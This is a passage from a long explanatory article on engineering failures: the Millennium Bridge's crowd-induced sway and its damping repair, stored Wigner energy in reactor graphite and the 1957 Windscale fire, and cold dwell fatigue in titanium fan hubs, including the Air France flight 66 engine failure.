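Belykh and colleagues tested the idea in three simulations, adding walkers to a bridge one at a time. In the first, walkers could not adjust the timing of their steps, and the bridge still became unstable once total damping fell below zero. In the other two, walkers could adjust their timing, but they became more coordinated only after the sway had begun. These results show that synchrony isn't necessary for instability, at least in a model. They are less useful as estimates for the real bridge, because the damping used works out at about 2 per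 cent of critical, at least twice Newland's figure.

The balance theory is also incomplete. People on a moving deck choose where to put each foot partly from how fast their body is moving sideways, but researchers don't know for certain whether they judge that speed against the deck or against their fixed surroundings. In a simulation of a deck swaying by 6 millimetres at 0.4 Hz, walkers added energy to the sway if they judged their speed against the surroundings and removed energy if they judged it against the deck. Virtual-reality experiments give some support to the idea that people use their surroundings. Carroll filmed ten people on a swaying treadmill and found that they responded mainly by changing where they put their feet, which produced the forces that make a bridge sway.

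### Evidence from feet and frequencies

The north span test can't settle the matter because, according to Newland, the organisers told people to walk at the speed that matched the span's natural frequency, at which falling into step is easiest.

A person normally takes about two steps a second, one left and one right, so the sideways push repeats about once a second. The centre span swayed at 0.49 Hz, so people would have had to walk at about half their usual rate to keep in step with it. In Arup's tests at 0.48 Hz, Low and Burnton saw signs of a snaking walk instead, like that of passengers on a rolling ship. Walkers can keep up a quick pace this way while their path curves from side to side with the deck.

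The Clifton Suspension Bridge in Bristol provides the best evidence against synchronized walking as the trigger. As crowds returned from a balloon festival, instruments recorded the bridge swaying in two patterns at once, at 0.53 and 0.77 Hz. Neither matched the average walking frequency. Carroll's computer model reproduced both patterns with simulated pedestrians who did not adjust the timing of their steps.

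Observations of the walkers are weaker evidence but mostly agree. Video from the Toda Park Bridge in Japan suggests that at most 20 per cent of people were in step. On the Millennium Bridge, the crowd's sideways force followed the deck's motion while its vertical force stayed random, which would be odd if most feet were landing together. Douglas Taylor, whose company supplied dampers for the repair, wrote in *Dynamic Results* (2002) that pedestrian motion "appeared to be purely random". A well-known video of the opening day shows dozens of people rocking together, and Carroll thought they were stepping in time with the bridge. Belykh and colleagues reply that the video shows heads and shoulders, which sway on a moving deck whatever the feet are doing.

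Some synchrony does occur: on another Japanese bridge, in Maple Valley, sensors worn at the waist detected people moving at the bridge's frequency for part of the time. Out-of-step walkers probably start the sway, and some of them fall into step once it is large. The evidence against synchrony as the trigger is stronger than the evidence for any particular theory of how people balance.

### The repair

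Arup considered making the bridge stiffer. To prevent walkers from making the centre span sway, it would have had to raise the span's natural frequency from 0.49 Hz to above 1.3 Hz, nearly three times as high. Frequency rises with the square root of stiffness, so the bridge would have needed to be about nine times as stiff, and more than ten times once the weight of the extra steel was included. Bracing the deck would have added only a few per cent to the stiffness, because the cables supplied most of it, as at Tacoma.

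The engineers added damping instead. They designed for two people per square metre, compared with 1.3 to 1.5 at the peak on opening day, and aimed to raise sideways damping to between 15 and 20 per cent of critical. They installed 37 viscous dampers, which resist movement by forcing fluid through a narrow passage. Most of these sit under the deck, attached to steel frames that each combine the small movements of a 16-metre length of the bridge. Four pairs of tuned mass dampers, which are heavy weights on springs that move against the bridge's motion, help steady the centre span sideways. Another 26 pairs guard against vertical sway, which had not been a problem but which some researchers thought possible.

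On 30 January 2002, 2,000 people walked across the bridge three times at different speeds. The bridge's acceleration was typically less than a sixth of the agreed limit. By then the bridge had been shut for more than a year and a half. Roberts, in *Lateral Pedestrian Excitation of Footbridges*, puts the cost of the work at 7 million dollars.

The repair succeeded nearly 20 years before the 2021 paper, even though the engineers who designed it believed the explanation that the paper rejects. They did not need a correct theory because they had measured k on the bridge itself. Adding damping was also a safe choice, since the critical number of pedestrians rises in proportion to damping in both Arup's formula and that of Strogatz and colleagues.

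A correct theory matters more for a bridge that nobody has tested. Arup's measurements covered only 0.48 to 1.03 Hz. According to Belykh and colleagues, people walking out of step can also drive a bridge with a frequency of 0.4 Hz. They warn that a designer who believes sway starts with synchrony could wrongly decide that such a bridge needs no dampers, because hardly anyone would walk slowly enough to match it. Arup had reached a similar practical conclusion from its tests, which found no lower limit on frequency.

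### Earlier cases and the design codes

Crowds had made other bridges sway sideways before the Millennium Bridge. Even so, Building's *Not with a bang but a wobble* quoted Roger Ridsdill Smith, one of the Millennium Bridge's engineers, as saying that "nobody could have foreseen" its sway. Late in June 2000, Bridge Design & Engineering's *Engineers pinpoint cause of Millennium Bridge sway* (2000) called the phenomenon previously unrecognised. The earlier examples below come from a list compiled by Belykh and colleagues.

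| Bridge | Year | Frequency (Hz) | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erlach Footbridge, Germany | 1972 | 1.12 | 300 to 400 people crossing |
| Auckland Harbour Bridge, New Zealand | 1975 | 0.67 | Public demonstration |
| Exhibition centre footbridge, Birmingham | 1990 | 0.7 | Crowds leaving major events |
| Toda Park Bridge, Japan | 1993 | 0.9 | Up to 2,000 people |
| Solférino Bridge, Paris | 1999 | 0.81 | Opened six months before the Millennium Bridge |

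Yozo Fujino and three colleagues published a study of the Toda Park case in 1993, in a journal of earthquake engineering and structural dynamics. The study's title referred to synchronised walking during the sideways vibration of a crowded footbridge. Other cases got little publicity. Someone filmed the Auckland bridge swaying, but Ingenia reports that such incidents never became widely known among bridge engineers.

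Designers also had a plausible reason to ignore sideways forces. They had worried about marching soldiers since 1831, when troops brought down the Broughton Suspension Bridge in England, but that danger came from vertical forces. A walker's sideways push is only about a tenth of the vertical one, and engineers assumed that the pushes of a crowd walking out of step would cancel out. The phenomenon was known in 2000, but the earlier reports gave no measured force to use in a calculation, so engineers could not design against it until Arup's tests.

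The role of the bridge's novel shape is less clear. Arup's engineers say the shape was not to blame, and Roberts agrees that the bridge's dynamic behaviour was much like that of other footbridges of similar span. Arup had an interest in that conclusion. Belykh and colleagues, who had no part in the design, think the slender shape made the bridge more flexible sideways than most, and its low weight made it easier to shake. The Auckland bridge supports Arup's wider point, since it is a conventional road bridge and also swayed.

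Guidance after 2000 reflected different understandings of the problem. A 2001 British standard set an upper frequency limit of 1.5 Hz for sideways sway. Low and Burnton knew of no basis for that figure and recommend 1.3 Hz. The French guide that followed the Solférino tests limits sideways acceleration to below 0.1 metres per second squared so that walkers don't lock into step. If negative damping is the trigger, sway below that limit can still grow once the crowd is large enough. In 2016, the US guide specification also used a 1.3 Hz limit but gave no method for modelling a crowd.

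Designers must still decide how large a crowd to allow for, and their choice greatly affects the cost. Arup designed the dampers on a cycle bridge in Amsterdam for 0.5 people per square metre, a quarter of the Millennium Bridge figure, because the client expected few pedestrians. In Bristol, the trust that runs the Clifton bridge closes it at the busiest times of the balloon festival. Swaying can cause deaths as well as discomfort. In 2010 it set off a panic on a packed bridge in Cambodia, and hundreds of people died in the stampede.

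Belykh and colleagues conclude that no choice of frequency makes a footbridge reliably safe, and that designers should give it enough sideways damping for the crowd they expect. This is hard to do at the design stage because, as Low and Burnton warn, published damping values for steel footbridges are unreliable. They also suspect that cleaner modern steel may have reduced the unplanned damping that older bridges had.

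## Stored energy in reactor graphite and the Windscale fire

Energy can build up in a nuclear reactor's graphite for months before anything happens, whereas on both bridges the energy that caused the trouble arrived while the deck was moving.

The two reactors at Windscale, on the coast of north-west England, made plutonium for Britain's first atomic bombs. Pile 1 started up in October 1950 and Pile 2 in June 1951. Each was a stack of about 2,000 tons of graphite, pierced by 3,440 horizontal channels that held uranium fuel in aluminium cans. The graphite was the moderator, which slows neutrons so that they split more uranium. Air flowed through the channels to cool the fuel. On 10 October 1957 operators found Pile 1 on fire, three days after they had begun heating it to release energy stored in its graphite.

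### How neutrons store energy

Graphite is made of flat sheets of carbon atoms, stacked on top of each other. A fast neutron carries several million electronvolts (eV, a unit of energy used for single atoms). Knocking a carbon atom out of place takes only about 30 eV, according to *A Review of Stored Energy Release of Irradiated Graphite* (Gallego and Burchell, 2011). One neutron can therefore start a cascade in which displaced atoms displace others. Many soon drop back into empty places in the sheets, but some stay trapped between sheets. *Wigner Energy in Irradiated Graphite and Post-Closure Safety* (Environment Agency, 2002) gives the extra energy of each trapped atom as roughly 2.5 eV. This extra energy is called Wigner energy, after the physicist Eugene Wigner.

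Heat helps the trapped atoms to move back, and they then give up their surplus as more heat. Each must first get over an energy barrier, its activation energy E. For defects that share the same barrier, Minshall and Wickham, in *The Description of Wigner Energy and Its Release from Windscale Pile Graphite*, give the release as

dS/dt = −ν S exp(−E/kT)

S is the energy still stored in those defects per gram of graphite, T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, 8.6 × 10⁻⁵ eV per degree. The frequency factor ν, about 7.5 × 10¹³ per second, reflects how often a vibrating atom has a chance to escape. The equation is first-order, so the rate of release is proportional to the energy left. Each kind of defect therefore has a half-life of 0.693/(ν exp(−E/kT)), which falls steeply as the temperature rises.

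| Activation energy | Half-life at 25 °C | At 100 °C | At 200 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 eV | 21 days | 2.5 minutes | 0.06 seconds |
| 1.4 eV | 140 years | 21 hours | 8 seconds |
| 1.6 eV | 340,000 years | 15 months | 17 minutes |

Radiation damage stores energy in graphite, and less of that damage remains when the graphite is hot during irradiation. In measurements that Gallego and Burchell review, graphite irradiated at 30 °C stored about 2,600 joules per gram, while graphite that received nearly the same dose at 450 °C stored about 60. Commercial power reactors run hot enough for their graphite to release much of this energy during operation. The Windscale piles ran much cooler, especially near the air inlet, and the highest stored energy measured in their graphite is about 1,000 joules per gram.

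### When the heating feeds itself

Warming a gram of graphite by one degree takes a fixed amount of heat, its heat capacity c. If that degree of warming also frees more than c joules of stored energy, the graphite goes on heating without outside help. The condition for a runaway is

|dS/dT| > c

Minshall and Wickham's data for a graphite dowel from Pile 2 show how this works with real numbers. Defects with activation energies between 1.3 and 1.5 eV held about 137 joules per gram. In a sample heated at 10 °C a minute, such defects release their energy mainly between 147 and 209 °C, so

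|dS/dT| ≈ 137 / (209 − 147) ≈ 2.2 joules per gram per degree

The heat capacity of graphite is 0.7 joules per gram per degree at room temperature and about 1.1 in this range. Each degree of warming therefore releases about twice the heat needed to warm the graphite by the next degree. Once warmed to 150 °C, a perfectly insulated block of this graphite would keep heating itself to about 350 °C, releasing nearly all the stored energy in the measured range.

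Wigner energy can thus heat a reactor by hundreds of degrees, but burning graphite gives off about 32,700 joules per gram, more than 30 times the maximum Wigner energy stored at Windscale. The greater danger was that the heat from Wigner energy would ignite something else, such as the uranium, which reacts quickly with air when hot.

### What the British designers knew

Wigner foresaw the problem in 1942, while working on the American bomb project. He suggested that fast neutrons would displace carbon atoms, that the graphite would swell, and that a sudden release of the stored energy could heat the graphite. British scientists took part in the wartime project, but James Chadwick was the only one allowed to visit the reactors that made plutonium. A 1946 American law then ended official technical cooperation.

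The British designers knew that graphite swells under irradiation, and they chose air cooling partly because the swelling might have blocked water channels. In 1948 Walter Zinn, director of the Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, told them in which direction graphite swells, and they had to redesign a core already under construction. That same year the physicist Edward Teller visited Harwell, the British atomic research centre, and warned that a release of Wigner energy might ignite a fuel rod. William Marley, a Harwell physicist, had also warned that a release could make a fire worse. The designers judged the risk slight compared with the dangers of water cooling.

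The designers of the Windscale piles had measurements of how much graphite swelled, but far less information about when it would release its stored energy. Gallego and Burchell describe release curves with a large peak near 200 °C, but these were not presented at an international conference until the mid-1950s. By then, both piles had released energy spontaneously.

In May 1952, Pile 2 warmed up for no apparent reason while it was shut down. In September, Pile 1 did the same, and smoke came from the core. The operators hesitated to start the fans because fresh air could feed a fire, but they eventually did, and the pile cooled. Charred lubricating oil from the fan bearings had caused the smoke. Investigators attributed the heating to Wigner energy.

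Closing the piles would have delayed the weapons programme by up to four years, so the staff began to release the energy deliberately by annealing, which means heating a material to repair its internal damage. Operators shut the pile down, turned off the fans and restarted the chain reaction at low power to warm the graphite. Once a release had begun, they stopped the chain reaction and let the heat spread through the core before cooling it. In the first anneal, on Pile 2 in January 1953, two thermocouples (electrical thermometers) showed a sudden rise in temperature after nearly four hours. Scientists from Harwell attended the first two or three anneals and then left the operators to run the rest. At first the operators annealed after every 20,000 megawatt-hours of running, later after every 30,000 and finally after every 40,000.

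Later anneals needed higher temperatures, and each went differently. One explanation, from a 1961 British analysis summarised by Minshall and Wickham, is that a moderate anneal removes defects with low energy barriers but leaves those with high ones. The remaining defects distort the graphite, so new damage also settles more easily into high-barrier sites. After eight anneals, the pile therefore no longer behaved like a new one, and the operators in 1957 had no theory for predicting how it would differ.

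### The anneal of 7 to 10 October 1957

Sir William Penney, who had led the design of Britain's bomb, chaired the official inquiry. His committee sat for nine days, interviewed 37 people and reported on 26 October, 16 days after the fire was discovered. The government published a summary but kept the full text secret until January 1988. A journal reprinted the full text as *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile* (2017).

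The operators began using the chain reaction to heat Pile 1 on the evening of 7 October. By the next morning the graphite had started releasing stored energy, but many of its thermocouples showed falling temperatures, and the operators concluded that the release was dying out. At about 11 a.m. on 8 October they heated the pile a second time. Fuel temperatures rose sharply, and the operators cut the power. The Penney report found that parts of the graphite had still been warming when the second heating began. It named the second heating, applied too soon and too fast, as the main cause of the accident.

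The operators had limited information about temperatures in the core. It had 3,440 channels, but only 66 thermocouples in the graphite and 20 on the fuel. The positions of the fuel thermocouples suited normal running, when air flowed through the core. During an anneal the fans were off and the hottest fuel was nearer the front, so some cartridges could be much hotter than any reading in the control room.

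On 9 October, channel 20/53 kept getting hotter and reached about 400 °C by late evening. The operators let in air to cool it. On 10 October, with temperatures still rising and radioactivity appearing in the chimney, they turned on the fans. Then they opened a channel for inspection and saw glowing fuel. Hampshire (2025), in *The legacy of Windscale Pile No. 1*, thinks the fire had probably been burning for two days, in which case the air meant to cool the core had been feeding the fire.

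Carbon dioxide failed to put the fire out. On the morning of 11 October the staff tried water, although they feared that red-hot metal would strip its oxygen and leave explosive hydrogen. The water did little until they shut off the fans, and then the fire died down. The fire chief kept the water running for another 30 hours, according to NEI Magazine.

### What went wrong, and what burned first

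The spontaneous release of Wigner energy at Windscale in 1952 surprised the staff, though they had already heard of the effect. By 1957 they had been managing it for almost five years, and most of the failures that October were in procedure and equipment. The Penney report found that the operators had no manual with detailed instructions for a Wigner release. J. L. Phillips, the assistant manager, had earlier asked for enough thermocouples to give a complete picture of temperatures in the core, but the 86 they had were the best that headquarters could supply. When the operators decided on the second heating, which is easy to call premature in hindsight, they relied on the majority of their readings, but those readings came from the wrong places.

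Also, nobody understood the physics well enough to predict how a core with this history would respond to heating, which made good instruments more important.

What caught fire first is still uncertain. Penney's committee thought it most likely that the second heating burst one or more fuel cans and that the exposed uranium then ignited. It could not rule out that the fire started in cartridges of lithium and magnesium, two metals that burn readily, which were in the pile to make tritium for the hydrogen bomb programme. The cartridge design had changed shortly before the accident, in December 1956, when a version with a thicker rod and a single aluminium can replaced one with two cans.

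Nobody could examine the burnt core within 16 days, so the committee had to rely on temperature records and testimony. It inferred from these that uranium was the more likely cause, and the case for the tritium cartridges is no stronger. The role of Wigner energy is also less certain than popular accounts suggest. The Environment Agency says only that it may have contributed. The chain reaction was heating the fuel directly during the second heating, and that heat is hard to separate from the heat released by the graphite.

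### The filters and the release

Sir John Cockcroft, the director of Harwell, had insisted on filters for the chimneys after he learned of uranium oxide dust around a reactor at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The dust turned out to have come from a chemical plant there. The chimneys were already under construction, so the filters had to go at the top, about 400 feet up, and engineers mocked them as "Cockcroft's follies". During the fire they caught much of the radioactive dust. They were less effective against iodine because the fire released some of it as vapour, as *Airborne Radioiodine* explains.

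Garland and Wakeford (2007), in *Atmospheric emissions from the Windscale accident of October 1957*, give the best current estimate of the iodine-131 that escaped, 1,800 terabecquerels (one terabecquerel is a trillion radioactive decays a second). They estimated the release from measurements in the environment and a new analysis of the weather, because the pile's instruments recorded little of use. They consider their figures for iodine-131, caesium-137 and polonium-210 accurate to within a factor of about two. The new estimates are higher than earlier ones because the plume seems to have spread further east than previously thought. Physics Today's *Windscale radiation leak twice as dangerous than previously thought* (2007) relayed a newspaper report that the release was double the previous estimate, a difference about as large as the uncertainty in the new estimate.

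Iodine-131 collects in the thyroid gland, and children take it in through milk. The authorities banned local milk for about six weeks in the worst-affected area, and some three million litres were poured away. McNally, Wakeford and colleagues (2024), in *Thyroid cancer incidence in cohorts exposed in childhood to 131I*, traced people born in Cumbria between 1950 and 1958. Among 4,709 births in the more contaminated areas, they found five thyroid cancers between 1981 and 2020. The rate was 0.68 times that in the rest of the county, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 1.56. With so few cases, the study can't rule out a small effect. An earlier calculation had predicted only about eight extra cases in the affected parts of Cumbria.

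### Modelling old graphite

The graphite at Windscale still holds Wigner energy. Plans for dismantling Pile 1 involve packing the graphite in containers with cement grout, which warms as it sets, so engineers need to know how much of the stored energy that heat could release.

They can't calculate the mix of defects from the pile's history, so Minshall and Wickham measure it. They heat a small sample at a steady 10 °C a minute and record the energy released at each temperature. At a given heating rate, each activation energy has its own release temperature, which lets them convert the curve into a list of energies Sᵢ with barriers Eᵢ. They then apply the release equation to every entry over the temperature cycle they expect in the container:

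dS/dt = −ν Σ Sᵢ exp(−Eᵢ/kT)

The long list of energy barriers is necessary. With a single barrier of 1.4 eV, the equation matched the start of the energy release from a Pile 1 sample but predicted a sudden drop that did not occur.

As a test, they used the list from one sample to predict the release from seven neighbouring samples, which laboratory staff had heated more slowly and then held between 120 and 150 °C. The prediction was too high every time, by a factor of 1.5 to 2.3, though overestimating the release is the safer error. Minshall and Wickham suspect drift in the measuring equipment and consider the general pattern consistent.

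Most of the energy should stay in the graphite during packaging, since releasing all of it would take more than 2,000 °C. But according to the equation, some energy is released at any temperature. Whether a container overheats depends on how fast heat can leave it. The Environment Agency's review found that a container filled entirely with graphite might heat up a great deal, while a container that was half grout would probably absorb the heat. In 2002 there was too little data to confirm either result. Laboratory instruments heat samples at least 20 times faster than a waste repository would.

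Researchers understand the heat release better than the atomic changes that cause it. One explanation of the 200 °C peak is that pairs of displaced atoms gather into larger clusters, and another is that bonds between neighbouring sheets break. *Defect topology and annihilation by cooperative cascading movement of atoms* (2020) combined experiments on graphite from India's CIRUS reactor with computer simulations to propose a detailed mechanism. A related paper, *Neutron-Irradiation Induced Magnetization and Persistent Defects at High Temperatures in Graphite* (2020), found many defects still present well above 380 °C, the temperature at which it considers the Wigner energy fully released. It is presumably referring only to the large low-temperature release, since Minshall and Wickham give 2,000 °C as the temperature needed to release all the stored energy.

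Newer reactor designs would take graphite outside the range of these measurements. Gallego and Burchell wrote their review for the US nuclear regulator, which was considering gas-cooled reactors whose graphite would operate at roughly 250 to 1,100 °C. They expect little energy to build up at such temperatures. But the evidence that less energy builds up at higher temperatures comes from graphite irradiated at 450 °C or below, and some samples irradiated at low temperatures show signs of a second release peak between 1,200 and 1,500 °C. Safety analyses at the time left out stored energy, and Gallego and Burchell recommended measuring it first.

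## Cold dwell fatigue in titanium fan discs

In 1972 a fan disc broke apart in a Rolls-Royce RB211 engine on a Lockheed TriStar airliner, and in 1973 several more fan discs failed far earlier than expected. A fan disc, or hub, is the heavy rotating part that holds the large blades at the front of a jet engine. It has to last for thousands of flights, because the pieces of a burst disc can tear through the engine casing. As in the Windscale graphite, the damage had built up inside the material.

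The discs were made of a titanium alloy called IMI 685. BEA's *Accident to the AIRBUS A380-861 equipped with Engine Alliance GP7270 engines* (2020), a report by France's air accident investigators, summarises engineers' finding that the discs' fatigue cracks had developed much faster than expected because the engines held a high load for part of each flight. An ordinary fatigue test loads and unloads the metal without a pause. Engineers named the effect cold dwell fatigue, after the pause at full load and the fairly low temperatures at which it occurs.

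The failures prompted extensive research into which alloys were sensitive. Titanium alloys are mixtures of two crystal forms, alpha and beta. Those with very little beta, such as IMI 685 and Ti-6242, were the most vulnerable. Ti-6-4, which has about 6 per cent aluminium and 4 per cent vanadium, contains more beta, and engineers came to regard it as having little or no sensitivity.

Experience seemed to confirm this. Ti-6242 compressor parts in General Electric's CF6 engines failed in 1985, 1991, 1993 and 1995. The disc that failed in 1985 was certified for 15,000 flights but broke after 4,075. Inspectors then found dwell cracks in 16 more CF6 compressor rotors that had not failed. Ti-6-4 discs and hubs flew for a very large number of hours with no reported dwell failures. That record was good evidence that such failures were rare in the parts then flying. It was weak evidence about larger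 parts or longer holds, because nobody fully understood how dwell cracks began.

### How a steady load starts a crack

Metals usually creep, or stretch slowly under a constant load, only above about a third of their melting temperature in kelvin. For titanium that is roughly 375 °C. But titanium alloys creep slightly even at room temperature, by an amount that depends on the direction of the load.

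The metal consists of small crystals called grains. Atoms in an alpha grain form a hexagonal pattern, and the c-axis runs through the middle of the hexagons. *An in-situ synchrotron diffraction study of stress relaxation in titanium* (2020) distinguishes soft grains from hard ones. In a soft grain the c-axis lies roughly at right angles to the load, and layers of atoms slide over each other easily. In a hard grain the c-axis lies roughly along the load, and the layers resist sliding.

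When an engine reaches full speed, both soft and hard grains take up the load. While the engine holds that speed, the soft grain creeps. Its hard neighbour can't stretch as easily, so it takes over some of the soft grain's stress, a process engineers call load shedding. After enough flights, the hard grain splits along a plane of atoms at right angles to its c-axis, leaving a small, flat crack.

A simple model of bars stretched side by side gives an idea of the sizes involved. Suppose soft grains fill a fraction f of the cross-section and hard grains fill the rest. The load fixes the average stress:

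σ = f σ_soft + (1 − f) σ_hard

If creep lowers σ_soft by an amount Δ, then σ_hard must rise by

fΔ / (1 − f)

If hard and soft grains fill equal areas, the stress in the hard grains rises by as much as the stress in the soft grains falls. If hard grains fill only a tenth of the area, their stress rises by nine times as much as the stress in the soft grains falls. Real grains share stress in three dimensions and less uniformly, but a small hard region surrounded by soft material is still the dangerous arrangement.

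As the metal gets warmer, the dwell effect worsens and then disappears. *Cold dwell behaviour of Ti6Al alloy* (2021) describes modelling by Zhang and colleagues in which the loss of fatigue life was greatest at about 120 °C. Above 230 °C, creep spread the stress so quickly that it no longer concentrated in the hard grains. Much of the case for load shedding came from models of this kind. *Cold Creep of Titanium* (2020) noted that, nearly 50 years after the first disc failures, experiments had not yet satisfactorily confirmed the mechanism.

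### Macro-zones and the dwell debit

A crack across one grain is tiny, but it can grow much faster through a macro-zone (also called a microtextured region), a cluster of neighbouring grains with nearly the same orientation. Macro-zones can be millimetres across, and a crack can pass through one almost as if it were a single large crystal.

The clusters of similarly oriented grains come from the way manufacturers make titanium parts. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance *Manufacturing Process of Premium Quality Titanium Alloy Rotating Engine Components* (2025) explains that the alpha phase forms in groups of parallel plates as the hot metal cools. Hot working breaks the plates into rounder grains but may not turn them much, so the grains can keep their shared orientation. Further forging makes the clusters smaller and less dense.

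Engineers measure the harm done by a hold as a dwell debit:

D = (cycles to failure without a hold) / (cycles to failure with a hold)

For Ti-6242, BEA gives a debit of about 2 at a stress of 90 per cent of yield and 30 at 105 per cent. In some tests, life keeps falling as the hold gets longer, while in others, holds longer than 40 seconds cause no further loss.

### Air France flight 66

On 30 September 2017, an Air France Airbus A380 was flying over Greenland from Paris to Los Angeles with 521 people on board. Its engines came from Engine Alliance, a joint venture of General Electric and Pratt & Whitney. Pratt & Whitney had designed the fan hubs and made them from Ti-6-4. When the crew began climbing from 37,000 to 38,000 feet, the fans sped up from 98 to 107 per cent of their reference speed. Centrifugal stress rises with the square of speed, so the stress in each hub increased by about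 19 per cent.

The hub of the right outer engine then broke into at least three pieces. One large fragment flew upwards and another downwards, and the engine lost its fan and air inlet. The crew landed at Goose Bay in Canada nearly two hours later, and nobody was hurt. BEA considered the direction of the fragments a matter of chance. If they had flown sideways, they might have pierced the cabin or damaged the wing spar. The crew had noticed no warning beforehand, and there was none in the recorded data.

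Helicopter crews recovered about 30 pieces of debris from the ice sheet before snow covered the rest, but none were from the hub. In spring 2018 searchers tried an experimental radar on an aircraft, then towed another radar behind a snowmobile for 430 kilometres, but found nothing. Analysts kept refining the aircraft's radar images, and in 2019 a team took a new electromagnetic sensor to the most promising spot and got a clear signal. The hub fragment lay 3 metres down and a metre from a hidden crevasse, according to Insurance Journal (2020). BEA received it in July 2019, 21 months after the accident.

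Engine Alliance had meanwhile concluded, on reasonable grounds, that the most likely cause was a tool striking the hub during maintenance. Inspectors found damage on 19 other hubs, and the deepest reported mark was 0.36 millimetres. The manufacturer calculated that a crack starting from a 0.38-millimetre mark could break a hub in 3,500 flights, and the failed hub had made 3,534. The company redesigned the ring that locks the blades in place, because mechanics found it hard to remove and seemed to be using the wrong tools.

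The investigators had rated cold dwell fatigue unlikely because no similar Ti-6-4 hub had failed, the forging process seemed adequate, and samples from a hub made from the same billet showed no unusual level of macro-zones.

The fragment ruled out the maintenance theory. Its crack had started 1.4 millimetres below the bottom of a blade slot, well away from the front face, where tools had marked other hubs. The crack lay in a macro-zone whose grains had the hard orientation. The metal met Pratt & Whitney's specification, and examiners found no manufacturing fault.

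Fatigue cracks leave fine ridges called striations, and in parts like this engineers usually count one for each flight. Pratt & Whitney estimated 1,652 striations, after adjusting for areas where flat facets interrupted them. Subtracting these from the hub's 3,534 flights suggests that the crack formed after about 1,880 flights, which Aviation Week's *A380 Engine Failure Could Prompt New Inspections* rounds to 1,850. The hub was approved for 15,000 flights.

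Two Ti-6-4 fan blades also failed before searchers recovered the fragment, one on a United Airlines Boeing 777 in February 2018 and the other on another Air France A380 in March 2019. BEA attributes both failures to cold dwell fatigue. They are further evidence that the alloy was never immune. But the blades were made from rolled plate, which is more prone to large macro-zones than a forged hub, so their failures are weak evidence of how common the problem is in hubs.

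### Why the tests had not revealed the danger

Pratt & Whitney had based its method for predicting fatigue life on tests of more than 600 specimens and 17 full components. All the specimens tested near the hub's highest stress had lasted more than 58,000 cycles. The company had also calculated safety margins of 1.35 against yield and 1.60 against breaking. But its method did not account for how long the load lasted or how large the macro-zones were.

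After the accident it tested specimens from similar hubs and found a dwell debit of 6.1 for a two-minute hold. That was too small to explain the failure. Without a hold, the predicted life at the bottom of the slot was 38,500 flights, so the hub's debit was

D = 38,500 / 1,880 ≈ 20

The gap may be even larger, because 38,500 is the life at which only 1 hub in 1,000 should have a crack, and an average hub should last longer. The stress in the slot was also under 80 per cent of yield, and no specimen had failed from dwell below 85 per cent.

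The length of the hold explains part of the difference. On this engine the highest stress comes during a climb at altitude, which lasts longer than a take-off. Engine Alliance's simulations suggest that a ten-minute hold increases the debit by 30 per cent compared with a two-minute hold, which would raise a debit of 6.1 to about 8.

Size probably matters more. If, to take illustrative numbers, 1 small specimen in 1,000 contained a dangerous macro-zone, a laboratory could test hundreds and never see one. A hub with the volume of 1,000 specimens would have a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one. A large part can therefore fail in a way that small samples of the same metal almost never do. The slot bottom had a larger volume of metal under substantial stress, although it was not the most highly stressed part of the hub.

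### Larger forgings and certification

Airlines want engines that burn less fuel, and a larger fan is one way to achieve this. A larger fan needs a larger hub, which manufacturers forge from a thicker billet, or bar of metal. Heavy deformation during forging helps to break up the macro-zones, but a thick billet may deform less than a thin one, so large macro-zones are more likely to survive. The billet for the flight 66 hub was 36 centimetres across.

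The macro-zone where the crack began measured 1.1 square millimetres, compared with an average of about 0.2. It scored 6.58 on Pratt & Whitney's intensity scale, which combines size, density and alignment, while most macro-zones scored less than 1. BEA describes it as ten times larger and more intense than average, but BEA's measurements suggest a smaller difference in size. Forging size was a risk factor but doesn't fully explain the failure, since other Ti-6-4 hubs from billets of similar diameter had not failed.

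Nobody could have rejected the hub for its macro-zone, because the only reliable way to find one was to cut the part open, polish it and map its grains with an electron beam. Factories inspect titanium with ultrasound, but the echo from a macro-zone was too weak to distinguish from background noise. Researchers are trying to improve ultrasonic detection, and *Investigation of the Influence of Macrozones in Titanium Alloys* (2023) describes an earlier experiment in which macro-zones produced a recognisable echo.

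Regulators did not ask about macro-zones either. When the engine was certified in 2005, the US guidance on hidden flaws covered only brittle spots rich in oxygen or nitrogen. Macro-zones are a normal feature of forged titanium, so they did not count as defects. Regulators also shared the general belief that Ti-6-4 was insensitive to dwell.

At least one company had reason to doubt that belief. In 2007 a component test led another engine manufacturer, which BEA does not name, to study dwell in Ti-6-4, and in 2010 it changed the loads it allowed on parts made of the alloy. It did not formally tell regulators or the international working groups, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) learned of the work only during the flight 66 investigation. BEA is not certain that sharing the work would have changed practice across the industry. A warning in 2010 would have come too late to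 change the design of the engine that failed, which dated from September 2009, but it could have led to inspections or a shorter approved life.

### Changes up to 2026

In August 2019 Engine Alliance told airlines to inspect the blade slots every 330 flights with eddy currents, which reveal cracks at or near a metal surface. In November it added ultrasound to look for deeper cracks. The crack in flight 66's hub grew below the surface for about 773 flights, then reached the slot and was there for roughly 880 more. Eddy current inspections every 330 flights would have taken place at least twice during those 880 flights. By March 2020 inspectors had found no cracks in other hubs. Mechanics must remove the blades for each inspection, which could damage a hub, though the redesigned locking ring reduces this risk.

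BEA asked EASA and the FAA to control the risk in new designs and to review parts already in service. The FAA revised its 1998 manufacturing guidance in September 2025. It now asks companies to limit the severity of macro-zones at each stage of production, though compliance is voluntary. The FAA expects this guidance to change because "much has yet to be learned".

EASA went further in a proposal of June 2026. EASA's *Cold Dwell Fatigue in Titanium Rotor Critical Parts* (2026) states that no titanium alloy should be exempt from a dwell assessment and rates Ti-6-4 as having medium susceptibility. Under its default rule, a region of a part needs further study if, for at least 2 seconds of a flight,

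σ_combined > 0.5 σ_yield and T < 200 °C

The combined stress includes any stress that manufacturing left in the metal. The manufacturer must then either justify a different threshold or use a predictive model, and check either method against full components. If the stress in flight 66's slot was near BEA's upper limit of 80 per cent of yield, it would have triggered this rule.

The threshold comes from an industry survey of problems with dwell in all titanium alloys. Like many older safety factors, it is fitted to past cases, so it might not cover parts of a new size or parts made by a new method. The proposed guidance is for new engines and major design changes, and consultation on it closed on 10 July 2026.

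### What engineers still cannot predict

Pratt & Whitney and its partners can predict dwell life to within a factor of 2 for small specimens whose macro-zones researchers have already mapped. The life of a finished hub is much harder to predict because engineers can't map its macro-zones without destroying it. They can try to simulate how forging will arrange the grains, but BEA judged in 2020 that such simulations were not yet reliable enough for real parts.

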